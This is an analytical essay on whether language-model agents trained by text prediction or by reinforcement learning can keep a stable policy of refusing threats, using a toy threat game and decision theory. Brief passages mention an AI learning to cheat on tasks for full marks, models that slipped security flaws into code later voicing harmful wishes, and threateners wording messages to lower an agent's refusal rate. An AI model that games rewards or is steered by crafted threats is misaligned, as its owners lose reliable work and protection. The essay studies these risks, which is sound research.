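# Can AI models learn to refuse threats by predicting text, or does it take training on consequences?

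## Threats, refusal and the two kinds of training

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece and is trained on an enormous body of mostly human writing. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which negotiate, send messages, spend money and run software on someone's behalf. People can gain by threatening an agent that controls anything valuable. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

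If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses, Alice may run the advertisements, which hurts Bob and wastes her money. But Alice would probably not have made the threat if she had been sure that the agent would refuse. A known habit of refusing threats can therefore protect an agent and its owner, almost entirely by discouraging people from making threats. When somebody makes one anyway, refusing it risks the threatened harm.

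Developers train models in two broadly different ways, and at first sight neither is an obvious way to teach a model to refuse threats consistently. In one, the model learns to predict text, and human text is full of people who paid the ransom as well as people who refused. In the other, the model acts, and training strengthens whatever actions led to good results, but the immediate result of refusing a threat is usually bad.

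### Threats, offers and warnings

In a threat, one party (the threatener) declares that it intends to harm another (the target) unless the target complies. To count as a threat, the harm must be something that would otherwise bring the threatener no net benefit. The target yields if it does what the threatener demands and refuses if it does not.

The condition that carrying out the threat would leave the speaker worse off follows the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a person who makes a threat as claiming to be ready to do something he would plainly rather not do. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker only points out what he would have good reason to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, but if she says she will shoot, she is making a threat.

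Threateners sometimes commit themselves in advance, which makes threats harder to distinguish from warnings. Suppose an extortionist has set a program to delete a company's files at midnight and cannot stop it unless the company pays. By the time the note arrives, the extortionist has no choice left to make, and Schelling accepted that such a note works like a warning. It still counts as a threat when judged by the extortionist's incentives before setting the program. Those are the right incentives to consider because the company's reputation could still have affected the decision to set it.

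Offers need a separate test. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. These definitions need a baseline, and the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the course of events one would normally expect from the course that morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick called it a threat, since the slave would prefer the moral course. That may well be right for questions of blame, but the incentive matters more for deterrence. This owner beats the slave regardless, so a reputation for refusing would not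 spare the slave any beatings.

*Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, points out another difference between threats and promises: a threat is a burden to its maker when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. A threatener who follows through after a refusal therefore takes a loss, whereas someone whose offer is declined usually loses only the deal.

### The threat game

A small game shows the trade-off exactly. It uses invented numbers for how good each outcome is for each party. The numbers could be dollars or any other measure.

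| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target yields | −10 | +10 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −30 | −5 |

Whenever a threat has been made, yielding leaves the target better off by 20 than refusing would.

The last row assumes that the threatener always carries out a refused threat. That may not hold, because once the target has refused, the threatener has nothing left to gain from the threat itself and would be 5 better off walking away. Schelling's answer was that threateners find ways to bind themselves, such as staking their reputation on following through, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on doing the damage. The assumption matters because if the target thought the chance of harm was below one in three, it would expect to lose less than 10 on average by refusing,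 and the puzzle would disappear.

Now let the threatener know how the target tends to behave. Call the target's settled probability of refusing when threatened *r*, its refusal policy. A threat succeeds with probability 1 − *r* and fails with probability *r*, so the threatener expects

10(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 10 − 15*r*.

This is positive when *r* is below 2/3 and negative when *r* is above it, so a threatener who cares only about the payoffs in the table will threaten every target below that threshold and none above it. The target gets an average of −10(1 − *r*) − 30*r*, or −10 − 20*r*, when threatened and 0 when left alone.

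| Refusal probability *r* | Threatener expects from threatening | Threat made? | Target's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | yes | −10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | yes | −20 |
| 0.6 | 1 | yes | −22 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | no | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | no | 0 |

The deterrence effect is the fall in the number of threats, and in this game it happens all at once when the target's refusal rate reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, refusing more often only hurts the target. A target that refuses 60% of the time does more than twice as badly as one that always yields. The worst policy is to refuse often, but not often enough to deter threats. With many threateners, whose costs and gains differ, threats would fall gradually as refusal increased, but a target could still refuse often enough to suffer for it and too seldom to deter anyone.

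The same arithmetic shows why warnings need different treatment from threats. Suppose the person giving the warning gains 5 from carrying out the harm instead of losing 5. They then expect 10(1 − *r*) + 5*r*, or 10 − 5*r*, which is positive even if the target always refuses. A reputation for refusing therefore won't stop a landowner from calling the police.

Real threateners also misjudge people. If a fraction *m* of would-be threateners misread a target that always refuses and go ahead anyway, the target loses 30*m* on average. A target that always yields is threatened by everyone and loses 10. Always refusing therefore loses less as long as *m* is below one third. That condition is fairly easy to meet, but it depends entirely on the harm being only three times the loss from yielding.

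### Whether to refuse once the threat has arrived

Schelling advised people who expect a threat to act early. They can do the forbidden thing before anyone forbids it, or share the risk with others so that the threat loses its force. Time locks on bank vaults work in a similar way, since there is little point in threatening a manager who cannot open the vault. A reputation for obstinacy also helps, and real obstinacy may help more than pretended obstinacy because it is more convincing. All of this has to be in place beforehand. It is no use being "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat." Schelling also warned that if the show of obstinacy fails to persuade and the threatener commits anyway, both sides lose.

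Causal decision theory, the most popular formal account of rational choice among philosophers, recommends the act with the best effects. Once a target has received a threat, nothing it does can undo the threat, so it should yield and take −10 rather than −30. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, gives a stark version of this argument. A blackmailer will keep a ruinous secret of yours for a single payment of $1. You are certain you will never face anything similar again, so refusing could not serve as a signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You can no longer avoid being blackmailed, even though people who refuse may be blackmailed less often.

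Without the stipulation that nothing similar will ever happen again, causal decision theory can also recommend refusing, because a refusal may deter future blackmailers.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the opposing case in *Functional Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety. Under their theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, taking into account everywhere that procedure, or someone's accurate model of it, has an influence. Their blackmail example builds on one in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once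 it is running. She can predict the victim's behavior perfectly, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

A causal decision theorist who gets the letter pays, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. So does a follower of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so she sends each of them a letter. A functional decision theorist reasons that the blackmailer will have predicted whatever her decision procedure outputs. If it outputs "pay", she loses $1,000, but if it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will never have run the program. So she refuses, and no letter comes because the blackmailer predicted that she would.

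A functional decision theorist may refuse to pay even when the blackmailer sometimes mispredicts her. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000, so she refuses even after receiving a letter sent by mistake. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.) The theory recommends whichever policy does better on average, which depends on how well threateners can predict.

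Critics find the case of the mistaken letter hard to accept. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an example in which you must take one of two open boxes. The left one visibly contains a bomb, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you will die painfully, because someone disposed to take it would almost certainly have found it empty. MacAskill objects that a person who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

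The July 2026 post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recasts this example as ransomware. An attacker encrypts the data of only those companies it expects to pay, since it loses something by attacking a company that refuses. A company that never pays is therefore usually safe, and loses its data only in the rare case where the attacker wrongly expects it to pay. The critics are judging that rare case, while the defenders are judging the policy as a whole, and the post expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle which of them is correct. Schwarz had similarly conceded that, in the $1 blackmail case, neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

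Both camps agree that a person who can bind herself to refuse before any threat arrives should usually do so. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, another post from July 2026, builds its case on that agreement (LessWrong is the online forum where much of this debate takes place). Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent whose source code is about to be stolen, so that other people will soon be able to predict it. Causal decision theory itself implies that this agent should pay for the chance to commit to refusing blackmail. MacAskill recommends judging acts and dispositions separately, so that yielding can be the right act even though the right sort of agent to be is one who refuses. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a hostile post from June 2026, makes nearly the same distinction, separating how to program an AI from which choices are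 rational. It also puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept functional decision theory at zero, which some of its commenters considered a poor measure of expert opinion. Levinstein and Soares (2020) set out the theory in a peer-reviewed paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Because a developer trains a model before the threats come, the two camps give the developer much the same advice, which is to build in refusal if enough threateners will be able to foresee it. But the disagreement may matter again once the model receives a threat. If the model reasons about the threat carefully and in the way Schwarz does, it will conclude that it should give in, even if its developer intended it to refuse.

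Schwarz suggests avoiding this problem by changing what the agent wants. A proud person who would rather suffer exposure than submit to a blackmailer refuses on ordinary causal grounds. In the threat game, a target that valued not giving in at more than 20 would do the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a human's), which could make itself a poor target by publicly changing its goals so that paying blackmail became very bad by its own standards. The threatener only needs to know *r*, whether the refusal policy rests on a theory of choice, pride or habit.

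### What each stage of training rewards

Training starts with predictive pretraining. The model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training program then calculates a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise *p*. Repeating this process over a vast amount of text produces a base model.

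Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text accurately. If the next line of a novel has a father paying his son's kidnapper, the model scores better for having given that line a high probability, whether or not paying was wise. How often such a model would itself give in to threats depends on how the text leads it to predict the threatened person will respond.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict text, but the text consists of example answers that the developer has chosen. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of teaching a model to be brief by training it on pairs such as a question about who was president before Clinton and the answer "Bush Sr." The model is rewarded for matching the example. A developer who wanted a model to refuse threats could write examples of refusal. Consequences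 would then affect training only through the developer's judgement, because the model's score would not depend on what happened to anyone who refused.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with numerical rewards rather than a text to match. The model produces an answer or takes an action, the result receives a reward, and training makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. The reward might come from a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In agentic training, the model takes several actions in a row, perhaps searching for information, writing to a supplier and placing an order, and the reward depends on the outcome.

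The bare method rewards whatever raises the score, so what it teaches about threats depends heavily on which results are counted. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training credits a reward to earlier actions. If every episode starts after the ransom note has arrived, the rewards will reflect the difference between −10 and −30, but not the threats that a reputation for firmness would have prevented.

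### What a stable refusal policy has to do

An average *r* above 2/3 is not enough to deter threats, because the threatener chooses the approach. Suppose a model refuses 90% of blunt demands but only 50% of demands that look like a lawyer's letter. Threateners will send lawyer's letters and expect to gain 2.5 from each. Deterrence therefore depends roughly on the lowest refusal probability that a threatener can find. This may be easier to find with software than with people. Yudkowsky and Soares note that programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Someone with access to the same model could try a hundred wordings in private before sending one.

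A refusal policy is stable if *r* stays the same across wordings, across settings and through further training. For example, *r* should be the same when the model is chatting as when it is managing an account. Near the threshold, a small drop in *r* can make the model's results much worse. If an update meant to make a model more accommodating lowered *r* from 0.7 to 0.6, the model's average result in the threat game would fall from 0 to −22.

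The policy also has to allow ordinary compromise. A simple rule of refusing every demand that comes with an unpleasant alternative would be disastrous, because most bargaining has that form. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* asks how to tell blackmail apart from an opponent who won't settle for less than $80, one who reasonably asks for $50, or a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. The barista's case is easy, since the café is better off keeping the coffee than giving it away. The opponent holding out for $80 is harder to classify because he would rather take less than lose the deal, so walking away would leave him worse off, just as carrying out a threat would. But if he walks away, the other party is no worse off than if he had never turned up. That makes his demand hard bargaining, and a good refusal policy would let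 the model haggle, split the difference or accept.

Threateners have an incentive to present a threat as a price, and honest people will sometimes sound threatening, so even a well-designed policy will make mistakes in both directions, some of which will hurt other people. Oesterheld and colleagues see harm to the other party as a drawback of committing never to give in, and they consider it unclear whether never yielding is a reasonable strategy at all. Schelling worried that both sides might commit at once. Then the threatener cannot back down, the target will not yield, and they end up in the bottom row of the table.

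Training therefore has to produce a refusal probability that is high for threats, ordinary for everything else, and hard to shift. A model trained to predict human writing might copy that writing's mixture of yielding and refusing, and settle at a middling *r* where refusal does the most damage. If so, reinforcement learning may be needed to raise *r* past the threshold and keep it there. But reinforcement learning might instead teach the model to yield, since yielding gives the better outcome once the threat has been made.

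## What a text predictor should do when someone in the text is threatened

### Why predictors copy frequencies

Suppose a body of text contains 100 passages that read much alike up to the point where someone answers a blackmailer, and in 60 of them the person refuses. During pretraining, a model has to give some probability *q* to refusal. With the −log *p* penalty, its average penalty over the 100 passages is

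−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q* is 0.6. A model that gave refusal a 90% chance would do better on the 60 refusals but much worse on the other 40 passages, and would average 0.98. At 99%, the average is 1.85. A model that ruled out yielding would incur an infinite penalty the first time somebody paid. Training therefore pushes *q* towards 0.6. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this kind of penalty a coverage metric, because a model can only score well by giving some probability to everything the reference text contains.

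*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument. It considers all the outputs to which a model assigns more than some set probability, and compares their total probability under the model with how often they really occur. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty, so the model could still be easily improved by training. A model is calibrated in this sense when the two match. OpenAI's plots, reprinted in the paper, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

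Calibration alone is a weak property, because even a model that treats every possible text as equally likely passes the test that Kalai and colleagues use. A good predictor also uses context. Suppose half the passages are about hardened negotiators, who refuse 95% of the time, and half are about frightened people, who refuse 20% of the time. A model that ignores the difference does best by giving refusal a probability of 57.5% every time, for an average penalty of 0.68. If the text makes clear which sort of person is speaking, a model that uses this can cut the penalty to 0.35. Training therefore strongly favours picking up clues about character.

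People refuse in many different words, but pretraining only scores the next token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models' probabilities also match real frequencies at the level of meanings. They put questions from four datasets to models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, drew many answers to each question, and grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Base models were well calibrated: among questions where the most common meaning made up about 70% of a model's answers, it was correct about 70% of the time. Calibration was unreliable when models wrote out their reasoning first, and in models that had been through post-training. The paper's explanation is that base models match the frequencies of meanings when it is easy to predict, before the first word, what kind of answer the model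 will give. That probably applies better to a short reply to a blackmailer than to a long negotiation, though the experiments used questions with right answers and did not involve threats.

### Adding up the characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a language model as a simulator that can produce an endless variety of characters, an idea they credit to the pseudonymous writer janus. Many characters fit the text so far, some better than others, and the model's probabilities for the next words blend what each of them might say. The range of characters narrows as the conversation continues.

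This gives a formula for the refusal probability *r*. For each kind of character the text might be about, multiply the probability of that character, given the text so far, by how often such a character refuses, and then add up the results. With only the negotiator and the frightened person to consider,

*r* = 0.95 × P(negotiator | text) + 0.20 × P(frightened person | text).

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of the same formula, with "latent concepts" in place of characters. The threat game gives these results for three sets of odds.

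| Odds of negotiator to frightened person | *r* | Threatener expects from threatening | Threat made? | Target's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.875 | −3.1 | no | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.575 | 1.4 | yes | −21.5 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.275 | 5.9 | yes | −15.5 |

At even odds, the model refuses more often than not, but not often enough to deter anyone, so the target loses 21.5, more than twice the 10 it would lose by always yielding. Either character would do better alone, since the frightened person loses 14 on average and the negotiator isn't threatened. A perfect copy of mixed human behaviour can therefore be a worse policy than any of the behaviours in the mix. Pretraining doesn't correct this, because its penalty doesn't include the target's loss.

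Passing the 2/3 threshold requires the negotiator to be at least 62% likely, or odds of about 1.65 to 1. We would have to check real writing to know whether it leans that far towards refusal, and the odds also depend on who is writing the text.

### The threatener writes part of the context

A clue multiplies the odds of one character over the other by how many times more common it is with that character. Suppose an agent's instructions describe a tough negotiator, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of the tough character. The threatener then writes a message with two details that are each three times as common in stories about frightened people, such as a mention of the target's children and a deadline in the middle of the night. If we treat the two details as independent, they bring the odds down to even, and *r* falls from 0.875 to 0.575. The message gives the model no reason to yield,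 but it makes the model less likely to follow a policy that would have deterred the threat.

Threateners prefer people who look likely to pay, so someone who is threatened in a true story is probably more likely than average to do so. If the threateners in the training text chose frightened people four times as often as negotiators, a threat alone would change the odds that its target is a negotiator from even to 1 to 4, and *r* would be 0.35. Fiction may shift the odds the other way, since novelists like to write about brave people being threatened.

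Bigelow and colleagues tested how such evidence builds up. They showed small chat models up to 128 example exchanges in which a speaker answered as, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist might, then measured how readily the models answered further questions the same way. Behaviour changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off. A formula for this curve, fitted to part of the data, predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. Near the steep part of the curve, a slightly longer prompt could change a model's behaviour dramatically, so a refusal policy there would be easy to overturn. These models had all been through post-training, so the evidence about base models is indirect.

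The model's own replies also become part of the text. If the two characters start at even odds, one refusal makes the negotiator 4.75 times as likely as the frightened person and raises *r*, the chance of refusing the next threat, to 0.82. If the model yields instead, the frightened person becomes 16 times as likely as the negotiator and *r* drops to 0.24. A threatener would therefore benefit from starting with a trivial demand, because one small concession makes a large one much more likely.

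Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of commitment with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model asked to do the same gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. Schelling said the target of a threat must decide to refuse before the threat comes. By the same logic as in the game, a model that might refuse has not made that decision in advance.

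*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that a conversation with a model can also be "rewound and rerun differently". This makes threats harder to deter. Suppose the threatener can start again after each refusal with an agent that has no memory of earlier attempts, and needs to carry out the threat only if every attempt fails. Refusing 87.5% of the time is then no longer enough, because the chance that the model refuses four times in a row is 0.875⁴, or about 0.59, which is below the threshold.

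### Always giving the likeliest answer

So far the model has drawn its replies at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can instead have it always give the likeliest reply. If the choice is a single word, yes or no, a model with *r* = 0.575 then always refuses and the threats stop, while a model with *r* = 0.275 always yields and the target loses 10 instead of 15.5. In the threat game, this rule never leaves the target worse off than random drawing, because it replaces every mixture of refusing and yielding with always doing one or the other.

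It also makes the policy brittle. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favor of refusing, such a model would still refuse every time after two of the threatener's clues, but would yield every time after a third. A more cautious threatener, who would lose 20 instead of 5 by carrying out the threat, would then threaten it. The same threatener would not have threatened a model that still refused at random 39% of the time.

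Reducing a model's randomness only partway can leave the target worse off. Developers usually control randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. This raises *r* from 0.575 to 0.65, just short of the threshold, and increases the target's average loss to 22.9.

The rule also picks the likeliest next token, which may not express the likeliest meaning. Suppose the 57.5% chance of refusing is split evenly among four opening words, at about 14% each, while everyone who yields begins with "Okay". Then "Okay" is the likeliest opening, at 42.5%, and the model yields every time even though most of its probability was on refusing.

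### Can a predictor portray someone who always refuses?

The formula allows a firm policy of refusing threats. *r* is a weighted average of the refusal rates of the characters who fit the text, so if each of them refuses at least 99% of the time, *r* is at least 0.99. After 300 pages about a heroine who never gives in to threats, a good predictor will have her refuse the next one. A developer could similarly put a description of such a person at the top of every conversation.

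A predictor can also reproduce the reasoning behind a refusal. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, point out that predicting the rest of a worked multiplication takes some grasp of the method. Similarly, a model that has learned to continue essays on deterrence should be able to work out that a foreseeable refusal removes the incentive to threaten. It should be just as able to continue Schwarz's argument for paying the blackmailer his dollar. Which argument it produces depends on whose essay the text resembles, so its predictions are a mixture of theorists' arguments as well as of threatened people's responses.

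Asking for a successful character is less reliable than it sounds. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show why with a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. The best plan is to pick three diamonds. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked what a winner would play first. Only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond go on to pick two more, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart, and the model picks a heart two times out of three. Its prediction about the players is correct, but it chooses badly because the prediction is based on their random later moves, whereas the model itself would always have played the remaining diamonds.

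Standing firm against repeated threats is similar, since an early refusal harms the target at first and helps them later only if they keep refusing. If most people in the training text who refuse once give in later, a first refusal predicts a bad ending. A model asked to continue the story of a target who came out well would therefore tend to have the target give in early.

Douglas and colleagues also discuss a problem with hidden information that earlier researchers identified. A stock trader in the data buys only when she privately knows that the price will rise. A model that copies her purchases without access to her information will buy at random and still predict a profit. People who refuse ransom demands often have private reasons too, such as a backup of the files or a friend in the police. A model with no backup could refuse as often as they do, and then write the rest of the scene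 as though one existed.

Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining the model on its own actions fixes both problems in simple settings, and they demonstrate this with small models. In the card game, each round of retraining on the model's own wins doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1, and so on. But this method selects actions by their outcomes, so it goes beyond predicting human text.

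Post-training can change the mixture more directly. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code have later said in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people, since a person who does the first is more likely to do the second. On this account, examples of an assistant refusing threats might teach a model that the Assistant is principled, or merely that it is stubborn, depending on what else the examples show.

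How much protection this gives depends on what happens to the other characters. Bigelow and colleagues found that directly altering a model's internal activity worked like changing the starting odds, and that its effect added to that of the prompt on a logarithmic scale. If post-training works in a similar way, raising the odds of the negotiator from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1 means the threatener needs four clues instead of two. That helps only modestly against someone who can write as many clues as they like. A character who refuses in every setting would be safer, because no clue could bring out a softer one. Current training does not guarantee this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute some of an earlier Claude model's misbehaviour to the model falling back on expectations from pretraining in situations that its safety training had not covered.

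### Predicting an agent and being one

One might object that a pure predictor cannot be threatened at all. A weather forecaster can predict that a flood will ruin a town without being harmed by it, and a model that predicts a frightened man's reply has no money or reputation of its own to lose. Shanahan and colleagues take this view of the simulator, which they say has no beliefs, goals or agency, although its characters can appear to have all three.

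In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to design a predictor around this distinction. It would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true. It would learn from a fixed body of data, and the consequences of its answers would never affect its training, so that it would have no stake in what happens. The data would also separate facts from things people have said. A ransom note would appear as "someone wrote that they will delete the files", and the victim's reply would be something to explain, so the predictor would not learn to write such replies itself.

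Ordinary pretraining makes no such separation, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Post-training may add preferences that affect more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues had a model write the outcome of a coin flip in the user's half of a conversation. Heads meant that the model would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would be asked to help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances over many versions of the test, which fits the idea that a base model has no preference about the events it predicts.

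The threatener does not need the model to have a stake. In the example of Bob and Alice, Bob stands to lose his business, and Alice cares whether the text his agent produces gives up the market. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a model can send emails and use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

Accuracy cannot determine which policy the agent should have. Suppose Bob's agent does whatever a public forecast predicts it will do. Then a forecast of "yield" and a forecast of "refuse" would both turn out to be correct. Alice makes her threat only if the forecast is "yield", so the forecast matters a great deal to Bob, but scoring the predictor on accuracy doesn't favour either one. Bengio and colleagues recognise that predictions can be self-fulfilling in this way, and they leave the choice between such predictions to separate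 code with explicit rules that people can inspect.

The same arrangement would let a developer use prediction without copying what people do. The code could query the predictor for how many threats an agent would receive if it always refused or always yielded, and how often threateners carry out a threat that has failed. It could then follow the policy with the smaller expected loss. These predictions would still have to come from human records, but they would depend on what happened to people who refused rather than on how many people refused.

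## What learning from rewards should teach about threats

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for results rather than for matching human text. What this teaches the model about threats depends on whether refusing changes how many threats it meets in training, which the payoffs of the threat game don't specify.

### If the threats come anyway

If every training episode opens with a threat, the average reward is −10 − 20*r*, where *r* is the model's probability of refusing. The reward falls as *r* rises, so any method that increases the average reward will lower *r*, whatever its starting value.

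Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods. In a common version, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. A model that starts with *r* = 0.575, like the evenly mixed predictor of the previous section, has an average reward of −21.5. Each refusal scores 8.5 below that and each concession scores 11.5 above it, so the model learns to concede.

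How quickly a model stops refusing threats depends on how often it refuses at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, derives a rule in which the push on each action is proportional to its probability times its advantage (how much better than average it does). The push on refusing threats is −20*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability of refusing. It is strongest when the model refuses half the time and tiny when it nearly always refuses. By this rule, a model that starts at 99% takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%.

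Sampling makes the timing of the decline partly a matter of luck. If the program draws eight answers from a model that refuses 99% of the time, all eight will be refusals in 92% of cases. They all earn the same reward, so there is nothing to compare and the model doesn't change. The rare batch that includes a concession causes a larger change, which makes up for the batches without one. If a model never yielded, training could not reinforce yielding, even though yielding earns more reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which policies are evaluated by the reward.

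But a strong starting habit of refusing probably only delays learning to give in. In Geodesic's model, the exact update always ends at the action with the highest reward if the environment is fixed. In one of its examples, an AI model can do 80% of its tasks honestly, or cheat and get full marks on all of them. If cheating is rare at first, the AI model learns to do the tasks honestly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. A habit of refusing should fade similarly if the AI model keeps training on threats where giving in earns more reward than refusing.

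### If refusing makes threats rarer

Now let the chance of a threat be 1 − *r*. This would happen if threateners knew *r* and differed in how much a failed threat costs them, so that the refusal rates at which they give up were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average reward becomes

−(1 − *r*)(10 + 20*r*),

and its slope is −10 + 40*r*.

The slope has two parts. Refusing the threats that are still made contributes −20(1 − *r*), because each refusal loses 20 more than yielding. Deterrence contributes 10 + 20*r*, the average loss the target avoids when a threat is never made. At *r* = 0.1 the first part is −18 and the second is 12, so a learner that follows the slope moves towards yielding. At *r* = 0.575 they are −8.5 and 21.5, so it moves towards refusing.

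The two parts balance at *r* = 0.25. A learner that starts above this point ends up always refusing and loses nothing, while one that starts below it ends up always yielding and loses 10. Both improve steadily along the way, so the second learner would have no sign from its own experience that it went the wrong way. Pretraining could therefore decide the outcome. In the previous section's mixture of characters, even a model that gave the frightened person nine times the probability of the negotiator had *r* = 0.275, just above the balance point. One more clue pointing to the frightened person would put it below 0.25.

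The figure of 0.25 depends on threats falling gradually as *r* rises. A single threatener who calculates correctly, as in the original threat game, threatens every target with *r* below 2/3 and none above. Against that threatener, a learner at 0.575 that refuses slightly more often still receives as many threats and loses more. It therefore learns to yield, although a jump to 0.7 would have ended the threats. In general, raising *r* by one percentage point helps the learner only if it cuts the number of threats by more than 2/(1 + 2*r*) percent. That is 2% for a model that always yields and about 0.9% for one at 0.575.

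Some threateners won't adapt at all, perhaps because they send the same message to thousands of targets without checking who pays. Suppose a share *m* always threaten and the rest respond as before. As with threateners who misread their target, always refusing then beats always yielding only if *m* is below one third, and the dividing point rises.

| Share who never adapt | Dividing point for *r* | Result of always refusing | Result of always yielding |
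|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0 | −10 |
| 20% | 0.375 | −6 | −10 |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | −10 | −10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −15 | −10 |
| 60% | 1 | −18 | −10 |

Following the slope can also lead a model to refuse too much. If half the threateners never adapt, a model that starts with a 0.8 probability of refusing still settles on always refusing. It then loses 15 on average, whereas always yielding would lose 10.

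### Why the usual update leaves deterrence out

So far the learner has followed the true slope of its average reward. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't necessarily do that.

The chance of an episode is the chance that the threatener makes the threat, multiplied by the chance that the model gives the reply it gave. The training program can calculate how the chance of the reply depends on the model's internal settings, because the model produced the reply. It can't do this for the chance of the threat, which it treats as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that learns this way is called a naive learner. If the threatener decided by reading about earlier episodes, or by testing a private copy of the model, then the chance of a threat did depend on *r*, but the program leaves that dependence out. The remaining slope is −20(1 − *r*), which is negative for every *r* below 1.

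The episodes without a threat don't fix this. They score 0, which is better than any episode with a threat, but the model made no decision about a threat in them, so the program can't credit the better score to a refusal.

Consider a model at *r* = 0.9, when the chance of a threat is 1 − *r*. It loses 2.8 on average, and the true slope is +26, which strongly favours refusing more. But the naive slope is −2, so training on it makes the model yield slightly more often. That attracts more threats, which train it further towards yielding. If training goes on long enough, the model always yields and loses 10, more than three times its original loss, even though each update made sense given the threats in that batch.

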